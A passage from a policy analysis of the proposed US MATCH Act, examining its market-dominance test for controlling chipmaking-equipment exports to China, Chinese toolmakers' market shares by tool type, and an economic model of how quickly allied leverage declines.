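ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, for example, would move from the middle band to a countrywide control. So would an early immersion machine with an overlay of 3 nm and an aperture of 1.20, because its calculated feature size is 193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.20, or about 40 nm, which is within the limit. Dry machines would stay outside the limit. The cross-reference therefore has much the same effect on lithography as the phrase "regardless of overlay" in the original bill, although it still depends on a technical threshold for resolution.

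The bill would also change how machines already in 3B001 are licensed. Sales to makers of older chips are now reviewed case by case, but the June amendment would apply a presumption of denial to chokepoint equipment for almost every buyer in China. The exception is for factories that already exist when the Act becomes law and are still owned and operated by companies from outside the countries of concern.

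Most of 3B993 is not on the minimum list. The original House bill presumed that the whole entry was covered but let officials remove items. Under the June version, an etching machine with 10 temperature zones, which belongs to 3B993, would be covered only if officials decided that China had no comparable supply. The minimum list also no longer includes items that only an allied government restricts. Under the April substitute, a machine that Japan presumptively refused to license for China would have joined the American list automatically.

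Cryogenic etching lost its special status when the substitute dropped the four named types. Neither the substitute nor the June amendment gives a reason. Immersion machines returned to the minimum list through the reference to 3B993, but the substitute has no similar reference for cryogenic etching. A cryogenic machine is on the list if it meets the figures in 3B001. Otherwise, officials have to apply the test.

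The market-dominance test can add machines to the controls but cannot take any off the June minimum list. That list includes "all" equipment in the chosen entries as they stood on 1 January 2026, and officials cannot remove an item on the grounds that China has caught up. Even if the Bureau of Industry and Security later moved a machine to a looser entry, as it did in December 2024, the machine would stay on the list.

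### Components

The test applies to components as well as whole machines. The June amendment requires officials to assess, among others:

- electrostatic chucks, which use electric charge to hold a wafer flat
- light sources for deep ultraviolet lithography
- certain radio-frequency power generators, which energise the gas in an etching or deposition machine
- impedance matching networks, which help that power to reach the gas
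- optics and lasers.

A component can meet the test even if the machine that contains it does not. Suppose Chinese toolmakers build large numbers of etching machines that are as good as American ones, but import the power generators. The machines would not be chokepoint equipment, but the generators would be, and controlling them could restrict Chinese production of the machines. Officials would have to repeat the test as Chinese firms learned to make the parts, because a successful Chinese generator could end that dependence without any change to the etching machine.

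The bill does not automatically control these examples, but it makes it hard for officials to leave them out. If officials conclude that a listed component is not chokepoint equipment, they have to explain their method to Congress and certify that the US government has no information indicating that the component qualifies. A single intelligence report about a shortage in China might prevent them from certifying this.

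The bill has a separate control for Chinese toolmakers. Any company that makes chipmaking equipment and has its headquarters in a country of concern counts as a "key semiconductor manufacturing facility". A supplier would need a licence to send it any item subject to US rules, with a presumption of denial, even if China can make that item. The market-dominance test therefore makes little difference to sales to these companies. It matters more for ordinary chip factories, which may buy a product freely if the test doesn't cover it and no other rule applies.

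### Who decides

Congress would leave most of the decisions to the Secretary of State and the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security. They would coordinate with the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. The first review would be due 90 days after the Act became law. One of the review's tasks would be to work out how to determine whether a country of concern produces a machine in high volume and to a comparable standard, because the June amendment does not specify a method.

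Officials have at least four gaps to fill. The most obvious is the meaning of "high volume". If Chinese toolmakers build 60 machines of one type a year and Chinese chipmakers need 200, officials could decide that 60 is a high volume for such a complex machine, or that it isn't because it meets only 30% of the need. The June amendment doesn't rule out either answer.

Officials would also have to decide how closely a Chinese machine must match an allied one to count as "comparable". It might be as precise but process 20% fewer wafers an hour. Under the Senate's definition, the answer would depend on which machine chipmakers would choose. The House wording could mean equal performance on every measure or only the ability to do the same job.

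The result also depends on how broadly officials define the product. China might produce many etching machines but none that can cut the deepest holes in memory chips. It may then have a comparable supply if officials treat all etching machines as one product, but not if they treat machines for deep holes separately. To separate the two, officials would probably have to use figures for depth, width or precision, much like those in the existing entries.

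Finally, officials would have to decide what it means for a country to "produce" something. A Japanese company could build machines at a plant in China, or a Chinese company could assemble them there from imported parts. The June amendment does not make clear whether the location of the plant, the nationality of the owner or the origin of the parts determines which country produced a machine.

Companies could give officials information in confidence. Toolmakers that compete with Chinese machines often know the most about them, but they would profit from a finding that those machines are already good enough. Chinese toolmakers also have reasons to exaggerate their progress to investors, or to hide it from foreign governments. Officials would therefore need evidence from factories that use the machines, which is hard to get.

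Toolmakers would learn from published regulations which products are controlled, but they might never see the evidence behind those decisions. Under the June amendment, officials can put their analysis in a classified annex or send their annual report to Congress in confidence. A company that disagreed would also have little chance in court, because the House versions adopt the provision of the 2018 export control law that exempts most such decisions from ordinary judicial review.

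Officials would repeat the review every year. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the first review would be due in late March 2027 and the Act would expire at the end of December 2031, which allows for five reviews. If officials found a comparable Chinese supply of a product, they could remove that product from the test, but not from the minimum list.

When the Act expired, officials would no longer have to apply the test. The controls might continue, because the Commerce Department can separately restrict exports under the 2018 law. The original Senate bill had no expiry date, but according to Stan the December text keeps the five-year limit.

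### The older idea of foreign availability

US law has long required officials to consider other suppliers, but mainly as a reason to lift a control. During the Cold War, American companies complained that they had to refuse Soviet bloc orders for goods the bloc could buy elsewhere. The Export Administration Act of 1979 directed the Commerce Department to look into such cases of "foreign availability". If buyers could get enough of a comparable product from abroad to make the US control ineffective, the department was supposed to remove the licence requirement.

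An assessment could begin with a claim from industry or with the department itself. Officials then had to establish four things:

- the product came from a source outside the United States
- the restricted country could actually obtain it
- it was of comparable quality
- there was enough of it.

Assessors compared quality on features such as function, performance, technical approach and service life. They also checked whether the foreign product met the description on the control list, so the assessment relied partly on technical thresholds.

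US regulations define a sufficient quantity for a restricted country as enough to meet its military needs. This can be a much lower standard than the Senate bill's 75% of commercial demand. A country might need 20 machines to make chips for its armed forces and 400 to supply its whole industry. If it could get 50 from elsewhere, it would have a sufficient quantity under the regulations but only 12.5% of demand under the Senate bill.

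Few assessments led to a control being removed. Companies struggled to document what Soviet factories could make or buy, and the Defense Department often disputed the evidence. Many of the most advanced products came only from allied countries that had agreed to the same restrictions, so these products did not count as freely available. Even when an assessment found that a product was freely available, the president could keep the control on national security grounds. Under amendments passed in 1985, the government then had up to 18 months to persuade the other supplier countries to restrict the product too.

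One exception was a class of personal computers. In 1989 the Commerce Department lifted controls on them over the Defense Department's objections, after finding that the Soviet bloc could get similar machines elsewhere. Another was the dry etching machine that the Bureau removed from 3B001 in 2015. In both cases the product was already widely available, so officials were not trying to predict when a supplier would catch up.

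The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 replaced most of the older law. It states as a matter of policy that controls the United States imposes alone on widely available items are generally less effective. Officials weighing controls on emerging technologies must also consider how far those technologies have developed abroad.

Under the older law, a control stayed in place until someone showed that the buyer had another source, whereas under the MATCH Act, a finding that China lacks its own source creates the control. A Dutch or Japanese machine could be evidence of foreign availability under the older law if its maker was free to sell it to China. Under the MATCH Act, only production in the countries of concern counts, and the US government would try to bring Dutch and Japanese machines under the same controls.

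In past foreign availability decisions, the existing control usually survived when the evidence was unclear. Under the MATCH Act, unclear evidence could instead keep a product outside the minimum list from being controlled, because the Commerce and State Departments would first have to make a joint finding, and either could hold it up. If a product is already controlled, however, doubts about Chinese quality would favour keeping the control, much as they did before.

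### The bill's path through Congress

Baumgartner introduced the House bill on 2 April with ten cosponsors from both parties. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican from Nebraska, introduced the Senate bill on 13 April with another Republican and two Democrats, including Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader.

Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Baumgartner filed his amendment on 16 June. By mid-July lawmakers were moving to add the MATCH Act to it, along with two bills on AI chips, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. China's government called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

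The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version a week earlier for the same reason. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) also reports that President Trump was refusing to sign any other legislation until Congress sent him a bill on voter identification. These disputes, though unrelated to chipmaking equipment, could have delayed the bill.

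The conservative groups American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation wrote to House Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise, urging them to keep the export controls. They argued that China's ruling party was exploiting gaps in the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

The three chip bills gained support in the autumn after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive drew attention to China's access to American AI chips. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach them to the defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the negotiators needed. But on the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported a possible delay.

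Later that day, the leaders of the armed services committees released the negotiated text. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), it combines the bill the committee approved on 16 June with the one the House passed in July. The House draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is more than 4,000 pages long. The export control language from the three chip bills is identical in the House and Senate drafts.

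ASML publicly opposed the MATCH Act. The company told Dutch members of parliament that the restrictions could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation. It also fears knock-on effects across the chip industry, according to *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions* (Boero, 2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby against the bill.

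Neither chamber had voted on the negotiated text by then, though a House vote was possible that week. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president. Lawmakers can still remove the MATCH Act. If they don't, those who object to it would have to vote against the whole defence bill, and Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

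## Which tools can China make for itself, and which would the test catch?

Chinese toolmakers supplied 21% of the chipmaking equipment sold in China in 2025, by value, up from 4% in 2019. Lin, Rasgon and colleagues (2026) base this estimate, in the Bernstein investment research series *China Semicap*, on $39.2 billion of imports and about $11 billion of sales by Chinese firms. They expect the Chinese share to reach 43% by 2028. The share varies widely by tool. Chinese firms have nearly a third of the Chinese market for dry etching machines and almost none for lithography machines.

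### Shares by type of tool

Market studies measure either a country's share of world sales or its firms' share of sales in China. The second is closer to the MATCH Act's test, which concerns whether China can supply itself. The table gives both where available. The world shares are for 2024 and come from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, except those for wet cleaning and ion implantation, which come from Ashley Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* and date from about 2021. The shares of sales in China are for 2025 and come from another note by Lin and colleagues at Bernstein.

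| Tool | Leading suppliers | Shares of world sales | Chinese firms' share of sales in China | Main Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, Nikon, Canon | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | Low single digits | SMEE, Aishengna |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | US 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% | 27% | Naura, Piotech, AMEC |
| Dry etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | US 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% | 31% | Naura, AMEC |
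| Wet cleaning and etching | Screen, Tokyo Electron, Lam Research | Two Japanese firms 72%, Lam Research 16% | No figure | ACM Research, Naura |
| Ion implantation | Applied Materials, Axcelis | Mostly US | 13% | Naura |
| Inspection | KLA | No figure | 10% | Skyverse, Wuhan Jingce |
| Testing of simple chips | Hangzhou Changchuan, AccoTEST | China 69%, US 16% | No figure | Hangzhou Changchuan, AccoTEST |

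The two measures are consistent. China buys about two-fifths of the world's chipmaking equipment. If Chinese firms have 31% of the Chinese market for dry etching machines and sell little abroad, they should have about 12% of the world market, close to CSET's figure of 11% for the year before.

Chinese firms lead world sales in a few narrower categories, including testers for simple products such as analogue chips and single transistors, and deposition machines for products other than integrated circuits. For testers of complex processors, CSET puts Chinese firms' share of sales at 5%.

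### Lithography: prototypes, deliveries and production

Reports of Chinese breakthroughs in lithography often treat a prototype as if it were a product. The table separates the stages.

| Machine | Prototype | Delivery to chipmakers | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-line (365 nm light) | Yes | Yes | On a small scale, with 4% of world sales in 2024 |
| KrF (248 nm) | Yes | A few in the early 2010s | No |
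| Dry ArF (193 nm) | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Immersion DUV | Yes | First five due in 2026 | No, but about 20 machines planned for 2027 |
| EUV | Yes, but it has made no chips | No | No |

SMEE, a state-backed company in Shanghai, has worked on lithography since 2002. According to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, it has steadily sold only i-line machines, which buyers seem to use mostly for packaging finished chips. SMEE's KrF machine brought in about $50 million before the company dropped it for lack of interest.

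The AI Futures Project found no commercial sales of SMEE's dry ArF machine, the SSA600, but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reports that it was in mass production by May 2025. A government contract from December 2025 is better evidence of what SMEE can deliver. It was for a KrF machine with an overlay of 15 nm, ten times the limit for immersion machines in 3B001.

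China's immersion machine came from a newer company, Yuliangsheng, which has links to Huawei. SMIC began testing a prototype in September 2025. A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, has since taken over teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE. In July 2026 a source told Reuters that Aishengna had begun production. According to the story, published in The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), the plan was to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

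It is unclear how many have arrived. Reuters described the deliveries as planned, but a day later DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five. Chipmakers are testing these machines but not yet using them for volume production. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, so five is less than 4% of ASML's output that year.

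Nobody has published the Chinese machine's overlay or how many wafers it processes an hour. The *Financial Times* compared the design to ASML's NXT:1950i, which entered the market in 2008. Reuters' source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. The Chinese machine reportedly prints features for 28 nm chips in a single exposure and could reach 7 nm with multi-patterning, but a machine that can do this may still be too slow or too unreliable to make chips profitably.

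Forecasts of when China will have a competitive immersion machine differ by several years. The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* reports that analysts at the bank UBS expect Chinese companies to produce immersion machines in high volume in two to five years, or roughly 2028 to 2031. The AI Futures Project expects large-scale commercial use of the machines for 7 nm chips between 2032 and 2038. The forecasts are for slightly different milestones, because a factory could produce immersion machines in volume before any of them is good enough for 7 nm.

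The AI Futures Project bases its dates for China on how long ASML took. In one version, it judges China's 2025 prototype to be about as good as ASML's 2007 machines. From 2007, it took ASML eight years to produce the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips, and it took TSMC eleven years to start making such chips commercially. Adding those gaps to 2025 gives 2033 for a comparable Chinese machine and 2036 for commercial production.

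This method relies on the history of a single company, and China may not repeat it. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked, can take apart the ASML machines already in China, and have hired former ASML staff. But their suppliers are less experienced, and Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to risk production on domestic lithography machines when they could buy ASML's.

China is further from making its own EUV machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a government-backed team in Shenzhen had built a machine that produces EUV light but had not made a working chip. The team's official target for working chips is 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, acknowledged in October 2026 that China still relied on DUV machines while researchers worked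 on EUV. UBS expects no viable Chinese alternative to ASML's EUV machines within a decade, and the AI Futures Project's dates range from 2037 to 2044.

### Etching, deposition and the other tools

The two strongest Chinese toolmakers are Naura, in Beijing, and AMEC, in Shanghai. Together they account for about 95%, by value, of the dry etching machines that Chinese firms sell in China. Naura has the wider range, with machines for deposition, etching, heat treatment and cleaning. AMEC concentrates on etching and has the better reputation for technology. By the end of June 2026, AMEC had more than 8,800 process chambers installed on over 220 production lines, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). The count covers many years of installations, and one machine can have several chambers, so it is a poor guide to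 current market share.

AMEC's etching machines are reportedly in use on production lines for 5 nm chips (China Daily, *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20*, 2026). A 5 nm chip also has many layers that are easy to etch, so this use alone doesn't show that the machines are close to the frontier. Ashley Lin points out that TSMC did not use AMEC's machines for the finest features.

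Chinese machines are most competitive for older chips. Lin and colleagues report that some now perform about as well as foreign ones and cost around 20% less. They still find gaps in yield, the share of chips that work, and in uptime, the share of time a machine runs. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* reports early Chinese tools capable of 7 nm production but says that toolmakers get too little feedback from factories to qualify the tools for high yields. Lin and colleagues are more optimistic because they find that leading chipmakers now let domestic toolmakers test machines on their production lines at an early stage.

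Foreign toolmakers' sales in China also suggest that Chinese tools fall short in advanced etching. Lam Research's revenue in China rose 36% in 2025, while Applied Materials' and Tokyo Electron's fell. Lin and colleagues attribute this mainly to orders from makers of advanced logic chips, a market where Lam has a larger share. Those buyers had a Chinese alternative for at least some steps but still bought from Lam.

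Chinese firms had 7% of world sales of deposition tools in 2024, but that average is misleading because their share varied by type of tool. They had 10% of sales for physical vapour deposition, which moves material from a solid source onto the wafer, while Applied Materials and other American firms had 86%. Chinese firms had less than 1% for atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time and is essential for the most advanced chips.

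Progress in cleaning machines is harder to judge. TrendForce (2026) reports that Chinese firms are increasingly prominent, and the cleaning specialist ACM Research had revenue of $901 million in 2025. But according to Bernstein, Chinese firms' sales of cleaning machines grew by only 8% that year, compared with 37% for dry etching and 67% for deposition.

Chinese firms' sales of ion implanters and inspection machines grew faster, from a low base. In 2025, their sales of implanters rose by 86% and of inspection machines by 63%. Naura, which recorded its first revenue from implanters that year, already had 27% of Chinese firms' implanter sales. Chris McGuire's testimony to Congress, *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), puts the share of five American, Dutch and Japanese companies at 100% for inspection tools. Bernstein's figure of 10% for Chinese firms' share in China suggests that this can only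 be true of the most advanced tools.

A factory's weakest tool limits what it can make. McGuire estimated that a factory with only Chinese equipment could probably produce nothing more advanced than 90 nm chips, which first went on sale in 2004. The immersion machines now in testing could raise that limit. But in early 2026, several Chinese chip executives and academics were still proposing, as goals, a secure all-Chinese supply chain for 28 nm chips and a trial production line for 7 nm.

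### Components

China's dependence on foreign suppliers is clearest in optics. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2026 that the Chinese immersion machine uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that engineers took parts for the EUV prototype from used ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, some of them bought at auction. Second-hand parts are enough for a few test machines but probably not for making dozens a year.

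A state institute in Changchun that is developing Chinese optics got EUV light to work in a complete optical system in early 2025, but one of Reuters' sources said the institute remained behind Zeiss in accuracy and consistency. Tom's Hardware attributes the limit of about five immersion machines in 2026 to delays in components, many of which Aishengna still imports from Japan.

The MATCH Act names light sources for DUV machines, but most of the published figures on Chinese light sources are for EUV. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV source and claimed that 90% of its parts were Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li 2026) put mass production three to five years away. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts. ASML's production machines use about 600 watts, and a weaker source takes longer to expose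 each wafer. These figures don't show whether China can make enough good DUV sources, which, unlike EUV sources, use a laser directly.

There is less evidence on electrostatic chucks and radio-frequency generators. CSET, Bernstein and the market researchers at Yole Group all count whole machines, so a Chinese etching machine counts as Chinese even if its generator is foreign.

The growth of Chinese toolmakers also does not show whether China can make tools without foreign parts. The United States has put most of them on the Entity List, which blocks sales of American parts to them, yet their sales rose by 49% in 2025. They may be using Chinese parts, but they may instead be using parts they stockpiled earlier or parts from Japan and Europe, where McGuire found few restrictions.

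Even a complete Chinese lithography machine would depend on foreign materials. Chinese suppliers make under 1% of the resist for immersion lithography, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026).

### Why the figures disagree

Bernstein estimates Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market in 2025 at 21%. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* estimates it at 23.2%. China's semiconductor industry association puts it at 35%, according to TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026).

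The Yole Group and Bernstein estimates are close in dollar terms. Yole Group puts all equipment sales in China at $46.7 billion, and 23.2% of that is $10.8 billion, almost the same as Bernstein's $11 billion. The two firms mainly disagree about the size of the whole market. The association's figure is much further from theirs. At 35% of a $50 billion market, it would be $17.5 billion, about 60% more than Bernstein's. If the association counted machines instead of their value, that would explain some of the difference, since Chinese machines are cheaper, but probably not all of it. The association's figures for individual tools are also higher, at over 40% for etching and deposition and 25% for measuring equipment.

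Part of the problem is that toolmakers report most of the numbers themselves. CSET's shares come from companies' own revenue figures, which the research firm TechInsights collects and supplements with its own modelling. The shares exclude machines that a company builds only for its own use and do not show where each machine was sold. Bernstein works mainly from the accounts of about ten listed Chinese firms. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that neither SMEE nor Huawei's toolmaking companies publish comparable accounts. These companies matter most for lithography. For 2023, CSIS found a Chinese share of 9.6%, while Bernstein had estimated about 15%.

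Company accounts are also too broad, because Naura makes equipment for solar panels and batteries as well as chips. Industry sources told CSIS that the solar and battery equipment brings in about 18% of its revenue. Tom's Hardware ranks Naura as the world's fifth-largest toolmaker in 2025, ahead of KLA, but TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts KLA in the top five.

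The timing of purchases and sales also affects the measured market shares. Chinese chipmakers have stockpiled foreign machines, so imports exceed what they currently need. Chinese toolmakers usually record a sale about a year after the order, while foreign toolmakers record it within one or two quarters. In a fast-growing market, this longer delay makes the Chinese share smaller than it would be if analysts counted orders.

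A high market share does not prove that a machine is good. Since the end of 2025, Chinese chipmakers have had to buy at least half the equipment for new production capacity from domestic firms. Some also receive subsidies for reaching a set share of Chinese equipment, so they may buy Chinese machines they would otherwise reject. CSET itself warns against using market share to judge a company's technical ability.

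Chinese companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress. A breakthrough can raise a share price or attract state money, and meeting a local-content target pleases the government. In 2023 an SMEE shareholder posted that the company had developed a 28 nm machine, then quickly deleted the post. In March 2025 Chinese media claimed that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026, but no primary source confirmed it.

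They also have reasons to keep quiet, since publicity could bring sanctions on them or their suppliers. Aishengna has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations. Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier, the company from which Yuliangsheng emerged, although the *Financial Times* has reported close ties. When Reuters described the EUV prototype, the Communist Party-aligned *Global Times* ran a commentary dismissing the story as Western anxiety, according to Asia Times. The commentary leaves open whether the prototype works. Executives who want more state support may also understate their industry's abilities. In March 2026 the heads of Naura and the memory-chip maker YMTC, among others, called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for national consolidation.

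### Five items under the two tests

The table compares the results for five items under the June version of the MATCH Act's test and under the current US thresholds. The last column shows where the two differ and where there is too little evidence to tell.

| Item | Does China make it in volume? | Is the Chinese version comparable? | Market-dominance test | Present US threshold | Do they agree? |
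|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machine | No, prototype only | No | Chokepoint | Countrywide control | Yes |
| Immersion machine | No, about five in 2026 | No, on the reports so far | Chokepoint | Countrywide if overlay is 1.50 nm or less; otherwise depends on buyer and use | Only at 1.50 nm or less |
| i-line machine | Some, but probably far below demand | Unclear | Probably chokepoint | No countrywide control | Probably not |
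| Common dry etching machine for older chips | Substantial sales, but a minority of the market | Some models | Unsettled | Usually no countrywide control | Unsettled |
| Electrostatic chuck | Unknown | Unknown | Unsettled | Countrywide if specially designed for certain controlled machines; otherwise mostly depends on the buyer | Unsettled |

Both tests cover EUV machines. The technical threshold covers them because their wavelength is below 193 nm, and the market-dominance test covers them because China has no production EUV machine. Better Chinese machines could eventually remove EUV from the market-dominance test, but the threshold would still cover it.

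The disagreement over immersion machines is about models such as the NXT:1980i, whose overlay is above 1.50 nm. China can't yet make a comparable machine in volume, so the market-dominance test would cover these models countrywide. Aishengna's plans would not change this soon. China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024, or 45 a year. If it needed 45 immersion machines in 2027, Aishengna's planned 20 would meet 44% of demand, below the 75% in the Senate bill. Under the June text these figures would not matter, because immersion machines are on the minimum list.

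The i-line machine is the clearest case of old technology that the new test might catch. It uses light with a wavelength of 365 nm. Even with an aperture of 1, the limit for any dry machine, its calculated feature size would be 365 × 0.25 ÷ 1, or about 91 nm. This is about twice the 45 nm limit, so the machine falls outside 3B001.

On CSET's figures, Chinese firms had 4% of world i-line sales in 2024. If China bought 40% of the world's i-line machines and Chinese firms sold all of theirs at home, they would have met about 10% of Chinese demand. Officials could reasonably decide that this is not high volume, which would make the foreign machines chokepoint equipment. But TrendForce says that SMEE is already displacing foreign i-line machines commercially, which is hard to reconcile with a 4% share unless sales have since risen or the displacement is limited to a few uses. To decide, officials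 would need 2026 unit sales and a comparison of machines that do the same job, since a machine for packaging chips may not suit wafer production.

Whether the test would catch an etching machine depends on how officials define the product and high volume. Chinese firms had 31% of the home market in 2025 on Bernstein's figures and over 40% on the association's. Either figure would make the foreign machines chokepoint equipment under the Senate's 75% rule. On CSET's figures, Chinese firms sold about $2 billion of dry etching machines in 2024. Under the June wording, officials could count this as high volume and then compare quality. If they looked only at machines for older chips, some Chinese models might pass. If they treated all dry etching machines as one product, the gap in advanced etching would count against China. The same questions apply to a common cleaning machine, but there is less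 evidence to answer them because Bernstein's published summary gives no Chinese share for cleaning.

Officials would start with almost no information about electrostatic chucks. They would need to know how many chucks Chinese firms make, whether those chucks work in advanced machines, and how many go into new machines rather than being used as spare parts. Chucks also vary so much that one with a single temperature zone and one with 20 could be separate products, and China might make only the simpler kind.

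Testers for simple chips are the product most likely to fall outside the market-dominance test. Chinese firms had 69% of world sales in 2024. That output would meet less than 75% of Chinese demand only if China bought more than 92% of all such testers sold worldwide, which is unlikely. Officials would still need to find that the Chinese testers are as good as foreign ones.

The case of dry strippers, which remove leftover resist, is less clear, although China ties with Japan for first place in world sales at 35%. Much of China's share belongs to Mattson Technology, an American company that a Chinese state-owned investor bought in 2016. China would be a leading producer of dry strippers if officials went by who owns a toolmaker, but it might not be if they went by where the machines are built.

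## Which test catches the right tools, and which keeps working?

A technical threshold roughly indicates how much a machine helps to make advanced chips, including those for AI and military use, while a market-dominance test roughly indicates leverage, meaning how much China would lose if it could no longer buy the machine. A control is useful only if the machine matters for making advanced chips and China lacks a good substitute.

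If a technical threshold covers machines that China already makes well, allied toolmakers lose sales and China is denied little. A market-dominance test can cover machines of little military value, such as i-line lithography machines, just because few Chinese companies make them.

The MATCH Act doesn't clearly exclude machines of little military value. The U.S. House of Representatives' April substitute defines chokepoint equipment only by US jurisdiction and Chinese supply, and later clauses control everything that meets the definition. Officials might still think they can leave out harmless machines, because the substitute requires them to identify chokepoint equipment "that warrant export controls to safeguard the national security".

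Supporters see this breadth as a strength. *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026), an article from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that whoever controls the equipment China can't make also controls China's progress in AI chips. A chip factory does need every machine in its production sequence, but a countrywide control on a basic machine also stops factories that make ordinary commercial chips.

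### Why leverage falls so quickly

In 1945, the economist Albert Hirschman studied how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain power over its neighbours. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) turns the same idea into a formula. In its model, a powerful country threatens to cut off foreign companies unless they do what it asks. The country's leverage over a company is the profit the company would lose if it were cut off and had to use substitutes, because the company will refuse any demand that costs more than that.

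The leverage depends on how much the company's costs rise when it loses the supplies. In a simple case, the formula is:

cost after the cut-off ÷ cost before = (1 ÷ s)^(1 ÷ (e − 1))

Here s is the market share of the suppliers that remain, and e is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers can replace one supplier's product with another's. Suppose allied companies provide all of China's imports of one type of machine, so that only Chinese suppliers remain after a cut-off. For the choice between home-made and imported goods, Clayton and colleagues set e at 3. The formula then becomes 1 ÷ √s, which gives these results:

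| Chinese firms' share before the cut-off | Cost of the same production afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10 times as much |
| 5% | 4.5 times |
| 10% | 3.2 times |
| 20% | 2.2 times |
| 30% | 1.8 times |
| 75% | 1.15 times |

The cost includes both the purchase price and the effect of using worse machines. When the Chinese share rises from 1% to 10%, the allies still hold 90% of the market but have lost half their leverage on the logarithmic scale that Clayton and colleagues use. A further rise to 20% removes only another 15% of the original leverage.

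*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives the example of Russia, which, after invading Crimea in 2014, developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. These alternatives were small by world standards, but they help explain why the 2022 financial sanctions had less effect than many expected.

The formula probably understates allied leverage over chipmaking equipment. It assumes that the buyer is small enough for the remaining suppliers to serve without raising prices, but China buys about two-fifths of the world's chipmaking equipment. Aishengna, with about five immersion machines due in 2026, could not replace ASML at any price. The result also depends heavily on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 1.5 instead of 3, a Chinese share of 10% would leave costs 100 times as high. The lower value may be more accurate for the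 most advanced steps, where Chinese machines are poor substitutes.

Even so, the formula shows how much leverage can differ between tools. With Bernstein's market shares for 2025, it implies that a cut-off would make production about 1.8 times as expensive for dry etching and 3.2 times as expensive for inspection. For lithography machines, production would be about 7 times as expensive if Chinese firms have 2% of the market.

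The formula also suggests that the Senate's version of the test is looser than the word "dominance" implies. An allied machine would count as chokepoint equipment until Chinese output reached 75% of demand. By then, losing the allied machine would raise China's costs by only about 15%. A government that wants to deny China machines rather than bargain over them might still think the control worthwhile, but could no longer expect it to do much damage.

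### Chokepoints that buyers can get round

A high market share can also make a supplier's leverage look greater than it is. Dallas, in *Rethinking Export Controls*, calls some chokepoints a "mirage" because the buyer can redesign its product or reach the same goal another way. He compares two Chinese companies that depended on American suppliers. Huawei designed its chips with American software, which had over 90% of the world market. SMIC made chips with American deposition machines, which had around 90% of the market in several categories and 60–75% in others.

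The controls affected the two companies very differently. Software suppliers can end a licence immediately, and Huawei also lost access to foreign chip factories. Its revenue fell by 29% in 2021, from 891 billion yuan to 636 billion. SMIC kept the machines it had installed and gained Chinese customers that could no longer buy from foreign factories. Its quarterly revenue rose from 5.8 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2019 to 13 billion three years later. Its average quarterly investment tripled, from 3.5 billion yuan to 10.7 billion.

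Other events explain part of this contrast. Huawei had sold its Honor phone business in 2020, which would have reduced its revenue anyway, and a worldwide chip shortage raised sales at most chip factories. SMIC's higher revenue also doesn't show that it could replace the machines it was no longer allowed to buy. Still, Dallas is right that market share doesn't indicate how quickly a cut-off will hurt, because a factory can run for years on machines it already owns.

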